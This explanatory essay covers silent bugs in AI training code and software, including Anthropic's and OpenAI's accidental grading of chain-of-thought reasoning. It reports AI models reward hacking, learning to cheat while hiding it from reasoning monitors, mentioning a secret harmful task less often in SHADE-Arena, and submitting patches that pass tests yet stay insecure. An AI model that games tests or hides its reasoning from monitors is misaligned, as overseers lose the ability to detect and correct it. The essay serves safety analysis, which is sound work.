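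The 88 errors came from almost every part of the system. About a third were in the user's own code and another third in the training libraries. Mathematical routines and hardware each accounted for 12%, and compilers, which translate code into instructions for the chips, accounted for 8%. Hardware faults have much the same effect as bugs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy processors with ones that silently make wrong calculations, and found that the loss could remain similar while the weights drifted toward a different solution. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) also reports many faults that give no clear signal, including some that make runs gradually go off course.

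These collections don't show how common silent bugs are. They include only errors that somebody noticed, diagnosed and wrote up, so the errors that are hardest to find are missing. The 2025 survey also selected for cases with a known cause.

### Checking the calculation instead of the score

If scores can't reveal a bug, developers can check whether the training program obeys rules that should always hold. For BLOOM, one such rule would have been that all copies of a small layer must have the same weights. Writing these rules by hand for every program would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that infers them.

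TrainCheck first runs training programs that people believe are correct, such as a library's official examples. It records which functions the programs call and how the model's weights change. It then proposes rules from a set of templates (for instance, that two values always match, or that one function call always includes another) and keeps those that fit the records. It also works out when each rule applies, since most layers are supposed to differ between GPUs. During a new training run, it checks the relevant rules and reports any violations.

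The researchers tested TrainCheck by reproducing 20 real silent errors. It detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Several methods that monitored the loss and similar measurements together detected only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether. In the reconstruction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect at the second step, and TrainCheck reported the drift at the third. TrainCheck also found six bugs that nobody had diagnosed.

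This is good evidence that developers could detect many silent bugs and so raise the removal rate for them. However, the method looks for code that behaves incorrectly, so it wouldn't detect poorly chosen settings that the code implements correctly. It also learns what is correct from existing programs. If all of those contain the same mistake, as many training programs did with gradient accumulation before October 2024, the tool could learn the mistake as a rule.

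Newer tools try to catch errors even earlier. *torchtest2* (2026) checks a PyTorch model before training begins. Its evaluation adds silent bugs to healthy models and records which tools detect them. Unlike in the surveys, the number of bugs to find is known, but people can plant only the kinds of bug they have thought of. Such tools don't seem to have become routine. In a March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) said current monitoring depends on coarse, noisy measurements taken at intervals.

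### Silent errors in code written by AI

AI agents now write much of this code, so it matters whether they make silent errors. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which seven agent systems tried to repair software from security-focused datasets, and confirmed silent failures in 170 of them, about one in six. In these cases the repair appeared to succeed, but the code lacked a protection it needed, had an inadequate one or contained a new weakness.

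Running the agent again doesn't necessarily help. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) identified tasks on which an agent submitted a patch in all five attempts and was wrong every time. Different models tended to fail on the same tasks, often because the problem description was easy to misread in a particular way, and eight of the tasks were not solved by any model. Such correlated failures mean that a second model may approve the first one's mistake.

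Agents can be good at finding errors that cause no visible failure when their only task is to search for bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that agents report with those that software maintainers fix. The maintainers mostly fixed visible failures and behaviour that contradicted the documentation. The agents more often found mistakes in logic that made results subtly wrong, and about 85% of their reports were valid. But at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of those valid bugs would still be unfixed after ten years, so better detection will do little for a lineage if nobody has time to make the repairs.

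All three studies cover general software, so they can't provide an error rate for training code, which could well be higher. An agent repairing ordinary software usually has tests that describe the right behaviour, but an agent writing a new loss function may have only a falling loss to go by.

### When a hidden bug matters

If a model works well despite a bug, the bug may hardly matter. People trained useful models with the faulty gradient accumulation for years, and Rnj-1 works even though about 1% of its neurons appear to be dead. Neural networks have far more weights than they need, and training can compensate for many defects. A company could reasonably accept a bug that lowers performance by a tenth of a percent if finding it would take an engineer a month.

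This argument works for small, uniform losses in things that developers measure. It is much weaker when the damage falls on rare inputs. Suppose a bug cuts accuracy from 90% to 45% on a type of question that makes up one in a thousand. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.045 percentage points. On a random test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about one point, so nobody would notice the drop. Even 100,000 questions wouldn't reliably reveal it. Thirty questions of the affected type probably would, but someone would have to suspect the problem before testing for it.

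The argument also doesn't apply to properties that no one measures. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on examples in which refusals are short and helpful answers are long. If the software processes one example at a time, the old gradient-accumulation bug gives each token in a refusal more influence than each token in a helpful answer. The resulting model might refuse too often. A mathematics benchmark wouldn't show this, and if the team did notice, it might blame the examples instead of the code. Later models trained on this model's output could then learn to do the same.

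Finally, a bug that is harmless now may become harmful when something else changes. The drifting copies in BLOOM did no visible damage until someone needed to merge them. BF16's rounding was acceptable in pretraining but could ruin reinforcement learning. The bug in Anthropic's shortcut caused no apparent trouble until engineers removed the workaround that had been hiding it. Each new model generation brings many such changes, so a good result from the current generation is limited evidence that its inherited bugs will remain harmless in the next.

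## How did one training fault reach several released models?

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its scoring software for reinforcement learning had been reading text that the company meant to keep from it. The error affected Anthropic's newest model and two it had already released, and a fourth model came out nine days later with the same error. OpenAI reported a similar fault in May. Anthropic's error may have made its models harder to check, whereas most silent bugs make a model slightly worse at some task.

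### Why developers keep reasoning away from the score

Current models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to find out what a model is trying to do. This works surprisingly well because models often write openly that they are about to cheat. OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* describes giving a model partly written programs and telling it to make all the tests pass. A second model read its reasoning and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. The accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports that a monitor that saw only actions and outputs did much worse. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cases of *reward hacking* (raising the score in a way the developers did not intend) included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought.

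Grading a model's reasoning can make it unreliable as evidence of what the model is doing. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass 60% of the time, earning 0.6 on average, while cheating always passes and earns 1. The grader also reads the reasoning and deducts 0.5 whenever the model writes that it is cheating. Open cheating then earns 0.5, less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. Over many attempts, the model learns to cheat without mentioning it. If the grader had never seen the reasoning, the model could still have learned to cheat, but it would have gained nothing by hiding it.

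### Anthropic's two errors

Anthropic disclosed the fault in its *Alignment Risk Update*, a report on Claude Mythos Preview dated April 7, 2026. A "technical error" had allowed the reward code to see the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether it had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to think without writing its thoughts down.

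Anthropic had already found a separate, smaller error of the same type in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in February, reported that the model's reasoning had counted toward the reward in fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Most of these came late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Anthropic disclosed the much larger error in the same model two months after the *System Card*.

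The safety research group Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, recounts that the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. After one of its own teams and METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic changed its training to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought, but the next model, Opus 4.6, had both errors.

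Disclosure also came too late for Claude Opus 4.7, the model after Mythos Preview. Anthropic released it on April 16, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the error was present in 7.8% of the model's episodes. He had expected this given the timing, and presumed that Anthropic would fix the problem for the following model.

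### How the error got from model to model

These models could share the error without learning it from one another, because developers reuse reinforcement learning *environments* from one model to the next. An environment combines a task with the software that scores it. If the scoring program receives the whole transcript when it should receive only the answer, it will do so for every model trained in that environment. Anthropic has not published the exact cause, but this explanation fits an error confined to three areas and shared by four models. Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it.

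Nothing in the performance measurements suggested a training error. A model trained with the error can fill in a spreadsheet or solve a physics problem as well as one trained without it, and its reasoning still looks normal.

A direct check would have taken little effort. Redwood suggests that someone could have read exactly what the scoring software received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a one in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of containing none of them. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would be much harder to find this way, because at a rate of 0.01% it would take a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including one case. Redwood also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. Like the rules that TrainCheck infers for training code, this test checks something that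 should always hold, however well the model performs.

Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to catch faulty environments should have taken a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and they assume the checker knew that the scoring software isn't supposed to see the reasoning. The confusion over Opus 4 suggests that not everyone knew this. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as AI systems take over development, because current systems mainly try to do well in ways that training might check and seem likely to miss a problem like this one.

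### What OpenAI found

Redwood had contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which it praised for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this training pressure. OpenAI later built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, used it to check past training runs, and found that some were affected. During the training of several models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models grading their attempts could read their reasoning. GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

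OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, though Redwood could not tell whether that meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one part.

OpenAI looked for harm in three ways, first by testing whether access to the reasoning changed the grades. Graders with access agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions were worded slightly differently. Any effect was therefore too small to measure easily.

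OpenAI then tracked a monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the score was unaffected.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately had graders put pressure on the reasoning, to find out how much pressure it takes to change what a model writes. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties the researchers examined. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

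### What Redwood accepted and what it doubted

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely.

The remaining doubt is about small, specific losses. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, and the comparison then could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of grades. Redwood describes how an even smaller effect might be enough to change the model's reasoning. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, and that the grader lowers its score only then. That would be 15 attempts in a million (0.1% of 1.5%). Redwood's figure is ten times higher, which looks like a multiplication error. The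 model could learn to stop mentioning the subject while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

Whether so few examples could teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning affected 1% of the grades in 1.5% of those tokens, it would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood considers it plausible that even this fraction exceeds the amount of training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages reasoning. OpenAI's own experiments are larger, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a habit of occasionally admitting to bad intentions might be easier or harder to train away than those.

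Redwood's reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had led the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. In that case, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal harmful actions that required planning, so monitors would keep much of their value, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

OpenAI staff said they considered Redwood's scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Redwood considers the case good for readers who trust OpenAI on the remaining points, but unconvincing for those who suspect the company reported only favourable evidence.

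### Did the reasoning affect the scores at Anthropic?

The exposure may have made no difference in many of Anthropic's episodes. If the task is to fill in a spreadsheet, a program can score the result by comparing it with the correct spreadsheet. Even if the program also receives the model's reasoning, that reasoning doesn't affect the score. Software can check the results of many tasks in computer use, office work and science this way. An error that affects 8% of episodes could therefore put pressure on the reasoning in far fewer.

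But Anthropic acknowledges that in some cases the reasoning reached *preference models*, which score responses by how desirable they seem. These are much less likely to ignore it. A preference model that applies general standards of good conduct would likely mark down a plan to cheat, and even one used only to check whether the task was complete might do so. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the exposed episodes used preference models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 8% mattered. OpenAI's comparison of graders gives some support to the more reassuring view, but it used different graders and probably different tasks.

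### A flaw that makes other flaws harder to find

If a model has learned to leave incriminating reasoning out, a monitor that reads its reasoning will raise fewer alarms. Alarms also fall when a model behaves better, so developers could mistake the damage for progress. This flaw lowers the rate at which developers remove other flaws, including ones unrelated to the faulty environments. Outside evaluators also depend on models' reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the raw chains of thought of their most capable internal models.

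The larger error might help explain a change already seen in Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested the model with SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one to complete without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. In February, Anthropic suggested two possible causes: the model had learned from the reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its ordinary answers, which graders do see. Nobody has shown that the larger grading error contributed, but readers of the February system card could not have considered it because Anthropic had not yet disclosed it.

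Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning for mathematics problems and another on a paraphrase, and the two performed about equally well. This is good evidence against a hidden code in the model's mathematical reasoning, but the test can't detect thoughts that the model never wrote down.

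There are also reasons not to overstate the accident's importance. Anthropic did not rely heavily on reading Mythos Preview's reasoning when it concluded that the model posed very low risk, and it wrote that such reading is not generally a reliable way to tell whether a model is attempting harm. Redwood suspects that ordinary training affects reasoning more than these errors did, partly because rewarding a certain style of answer can also change how a model reasons.

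Anthropic concluded that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." It first said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it revised this to an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview, which gives no assurance about failures nobody has identified.

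Correcting the reward code stops the pressure on new models, but it doesn't remove what affected models have already learned or written. Mythos Preview was first trained to reason on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic stopped using those incentives by Opus 4.5, but it lists them as a possible indirect influence on Mythos Preview. Redwood has the same worry about OpenAI, which also trains some models on the outputs of their predecessors. If the accidental grading taught any model to leave things out of its reasoning, training on that model's transcripts could pass the habit to models that never trained in a faulty environment.

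## How long do flaws last in widely reused software?

Anthropic's scoring error probably reached several models because developers reuse environments. Ordinary software has a much longer record of people building on old code. Few programmers write their own code for encrypting a connection or searching a list. They use a *dependency*, which is someone else's code that a program needs to run. A developer can add one with a single command and usually never reads it. Thousands of programs can therefore contain the same mistake while their authors all assume someone else has checked.

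### Four mistakes that nobody noticed

OpenSSL is a library that websites use to encrypt connections. In 2011 a doctoral student added a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still there by sending a short message and getting it back. The message came with a stated length, but OpenSSL didn't check that it was right. If someone sent a four-letter word and gave its length as 500, the server returned the word followed by the next 496 characters in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

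Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unreported for about two years. It was released in a new version in March 2012, and two security teams found it independently in the spring of 2014. By then about half a million secure web servers were vulnerable, roughly 17% of the total. One of OpenSSL's four core developers had reviewed the change that introduced the flaw and missed it. The code didn't check that the length stated in a request matched the data sent. Normal software always gave the correct length, so the feature worked and nothing crashed. The project also had few people to look for such mistakes, since it received only about $2,000 a year in donations.

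Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, lasted much longer. Bash is a program that runs typed commands on many Linux and Mac computers. One copy of Bash can pass a script to another by storing it in an *environment variable*, a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. The second copy was supposed to save the script for later, but if the text continued after the end of the script, Bash ran the rest as commands. The mistake dates from August 1989, and nobody reported it until September 2014.

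In 1989 the mistake hardly mattered, because the text normally came from the user's own programs. Web servers later began to copy parts of each visitor's request into environment variables, which let strangers run commands on some servers even though Bash itself hadn't changed. Attackers used the flaw within hours of its disclosure, and within days researchers had found five related flaws in the same part of the program.

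The third mistake was in a method proved correct in a textbook. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. To find the middle, the usual code adds the positions of the first and last remaining entries and divides by two. But an ordinary Java integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the two positions are 1.2 billion and 1.5 billion, their sum is too large and wraps around to about −1.6 billion. The program then looks for an entry at a negative position and fails.

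Joshua Bloch wrote a binary search for Java's standard library that contained a bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program (Bloch 2006, *Extra, Extra*). The same bug had been in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* for two decades. Bentley had both tested his version and proved it correct, but his proof assumed that the sum of two list positions would never be too large for the computer to store as an integer. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s. Bloch's first suggested fix for C and C++ relied on behaviour that the C standard doesn't guarantee, and he corrected it in 2008.

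Heartbleed, Shellshock and the binary-search bug all needed unusual input to cause trouble, but a flaw in the Linux distribution Debian affected every key that its version of OpenSSL made. In 2006 a maintainer removed two lines of code because a debugging tool had flagged them. One of those lines mixed in the random data that made keys unpredictable. Without it, the only input that varied was the number the computer assigned to the running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values, so an attacker could try them all.

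Each key still looked random, and it encrypted and decrypted messages correctly. Someone could have discovered the problem only by comparing keys from many computers and noticing duplicates, or by reading the code. By the time a Debian developer found it in 2008, Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian had inherited it.

### Measuring how long vulnerabilities last

A large sample of flaws is a better guide to the typical one than famous cases are. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might exploit) from 11 large open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. The original mistake is usually harder to date than the fix, so the researchers estimated its date by averaging the dates when programmers had last edited the lines in and around the fix.

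They tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. It was often wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but it overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days. Across the whole collection, vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and seven in OpenSSL.

The lifetimes closely fit an exponential curve, as we would expect if a vulnerability had the same chance of discovery every day, however old it was. Half were gone in just under three years, which means about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities were removed each year. We can compare this measured rate with the removal rate d in the earlier model, but it is probably too high for flaws in general, because the collection contains only vulnerabilities that someone eventually found.

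Most ordinary bugs are fixed sooner. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Half were fixed within about eight months, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. One 19-year-old bug began in 2006, when a developer fixed a fault that could freeze part of the network code and introduced a slow memory leak. Reproducing the leak took about 20 minutes of running one particular test in a loop.

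Qu also reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. She identified bugs through a tag that developers add to fixes, and few used it in the early 2010s, so quick repairs from that period are mostly missing from her data. The 2022 figure also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

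### Fixes that don't reach every copy

Even after someone repairs a flaw, other copies of the code may keep it. A scan in 2019, five years after the Heartbleed fix, still found about 91,000 vulnerable devices. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1,411 Java libraries and found that 9.7% of their known vulnerabilities were still present in the latest release. These had persisted for an average of 11.3 years. Older versions still in use also tend to wait longer for fixes. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), the median time to a fix was about 3.0 years for version 6.12 of the kernel and 7.3 years for the older version 5.4.

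A fix can also miss a copy of the code because nobody remembers that the copies are related. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, MIT and the operating system FreeBSD both used code that the University of Michigan had written by 2000. MIT fixed a serious flaw in its copy in 2007. FreeBSD imported the unfixed code the next year and kept the flaw until March 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had found it. The blog argues that the model was simply recalling MIT's fix from its training data. If so, the discovery is weaker evidence of the model's skill, but a model that recalls old fixes is still useful for finding copies that never received them.

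### Does old code get cleaner?

Code should improve with age if developers keep removing flaws and don't add new ones. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, studied 22 years of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years in Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

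Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed rose by about 43 days per year. The researchers thought it more likely that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. The average age could also have risen because developers were introducing fewer new flaws and working through the old ones, but then the distribution of ages should have changed shape, and it remained exponential. The spread of *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and detect crashes, had no visible effect on how long flaws lasted in Linux.

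The researchers did see one sign of maturity. Vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest, and in some projects the gap was growing. The oldest parts may have had few vulnerabilities left, or people may not have been looking there or may have missed the flaws that were there. The researchers doubted that people searched old code much less thoroughly, but they had no way to test how many flaws remained.

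### What AI found in old code

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of them 10 or 20 years old. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the oldest, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which parts have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code for this, which dates from 1998, would crash if a single report closed the only gap and revealed a new one. That required the start of the reported range to be both below one position and above a higher one, which is impossible if positions are compared correctly. But the code never checked whether the start was reasonable. A remote attacker could choose one about two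 billion places away, which made the subtraction that compared positions overflow, much like the addition in binary search. Both conditions then appeared to be true, and the computer crashed.

Another bug was in FFmpeg, a library that most major video services use. Code from 2003 used the number 65,535 to mark parts of a picture that didn't yet belong to any section. This became dangerous when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. If a picture had 65,536 sections, one of them would have that number, and the program would confuse it with the unassigned parts and write data in the wrong place. Real videos have only a few sections per picture, and 16 years of human review and fuzzing missed the problem.

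The researchers gave Claude the source code and a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability, then let it read the code and run experiments. They started a separate copy on each promising file. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Reading code differs from running it on random inputs because a reader doesn't have to trigger a supposedly impossible condition to notice that it can happen.

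Anthropic also gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reports that in the first weeks Anthropic and these partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Security experts checked 1,752 of the findings the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved that rating.

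Better searching can also show that old code has more flaws than its past rate of fixes suggested. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) studied the Linux kernel's history using Claude models, which did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text. From 2018 to 2025, older code received fewer fixes, and the rate for code of any given age hardly changed. Then, between July and September 2026, developers fixed code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate, after a correction for better record-keeping. The increase was generally larger for older code. Old code rarely becomes faulty by itself, so most of the newly fixed flaws must have been there all along, and the earlier rate was low partly because they were hard to find.

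Beale describes the evidence that AI caused the increase as strong but circumstantial. Contributors declared some use of AI in about 30% of the fixes, and the number of fixes from first-time contributors rose from 258 in the last quarter of 2025 to 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026. The rise had not slowed by September, so nobody can yet say how many old flaws remain.

### Clearing the backlog

By the May update, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

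Repairs can also introduce new flaws or leave part of the old one in place. At the rates Beale measured before 2026, each kernel fix needed an average of about 0.09 further fixes within five years. If the faster rate of discovery continued, this would rise to about 0.17. In the earlier model, the number of flaws grows without limit only if each one leads to at least one more, so kernel repairs are far from making things worse overall. But these figures include only problems in the fixes themselves. Checking may also be getting worse, since the share of fixes to older code with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7% in a year.

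### How far the comparison goes

The code that trains AI models is ordinary software, so this history applies to it. The bug in gradient accumulation spread through a shared library, few people read the relevant code, and training appeared to work. A flaw that lasts for years could also pass through several generations of AI models. If a company removed 22% of its inherited flaws each year and produced four generations a year, it would remove only about 6% per generation. If each generation also added ten flaws, the total would level off at about 170.

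The true rate could be higher or lower. Attackers and paid researchers have strong reasons to look for vulnerabilities in public software, but outsiders can't read a company's private training code, and nobody earns a reward for finding that it wastes some of its data. However, the company controls all copies of its code and can have AI search them at any time. The results from 2026 are encouraging here, but people wrote almost all of the old code that Claude examined, and it may be worse at finding mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

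The comparison is much weaker for flaws in a model's weights. With ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, change it and see what the change does (Ken Thompson's compiler, which could hide a flaw that appeared in no source file, is an exception). Nobody can yet read billions of weights this way. Developers can try to correct a flaw by training the model further, but this may change other behaviour too, and it is hard to confirm that the flaw is gone.

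Debian's weak keys are probably the closest parallel to models trained with buggy code. Restoring the missing code made new keys safe but left the old ones weak, including those that people had copied to other systems. Users had to find and replace them. There were so few possible weak keys that Debian could publish lists of them, and making a new key took seconds. A company that finds a bug in its training code has no such list of what the bug did to its models, and replacing a large model can take months.

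## By what routes does a model's habit reach later models?

A faulty reward signal can leave a habit in a model's weights, and later models can pick up the habit from that model's output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the best-documented case, a trivial one in which several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins.

### How the goblins spread

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. The company checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and no test score had dropped.

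The habit grew much stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations the mentions of goblins came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without that setting.

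OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers that contained creature words with those that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't explain why the signal favoured these creatures over other playful language.

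The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't obviously explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the instructions tripled from 1% to 3%, for example, a rate of 0.02% without them would rise to about 0.06%. A model uses the same weights for all its personalities, so a change to its style in one can affect the others.

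OpenAI describes the spread as a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in later attempts.
4. Developers use some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The examples can also be used to train a different model, which could pass the habit to another generation. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

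OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention such creatures in Codex unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppressed the words but left the tendency in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove the instruction.

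There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged the habit, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 inherited it through fine-tuning data. OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples. The same reward signal may also have been active during part of GPT-5.5's own training. As *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cautions, finding the same failure in several descendants does not prove that one passed it to another, because they may share a cause. It is also hard to tell what happened to such tics afterwards, since *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence up to October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

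### Examples written by earlier models

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example answers, including words unrelated to why someone chose the example. Suppose a developer selects 10,000 clear and correct explanations written by an older model, and 200 of them happen to mention a goblin. The new model learns to explain clearly and to mention a goblin in about 2% of similar explanations. A reviewer who reads 20 of the examples has about a two-thirds chance (0.98^20) of seeing no goblin. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained examples of this type.

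A student model can also acquire a teacher model's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait, such as lists of numbers. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

### Grades from related models

A model that grades answers can influence a successor without writing any of its training text. If a new model produces two equally good answers and the grader prefers the one in its own style, training makes the new model more likely to use that style. Many studies have therefore tested whether models prefer their own output, or that of related models, over the output of other models.

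Such a preference is difficult to separate from real differences in quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models compare one another's answers to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's the worst, so even a fair judge would have favoured Qwen. This made the Qwen judge look strongly biased towards its own family at first, and the Yi judge not biased at all. The researchers therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers in 49.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while the other judges preferred them in 42.1%. All four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and the effect remained when the researchers took human ratings of quality into account.

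Much of this preference may come from familiarity. On average, each model gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. Familiarity would explain why hiding names doesn't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote them removed only about 8% of the bias.

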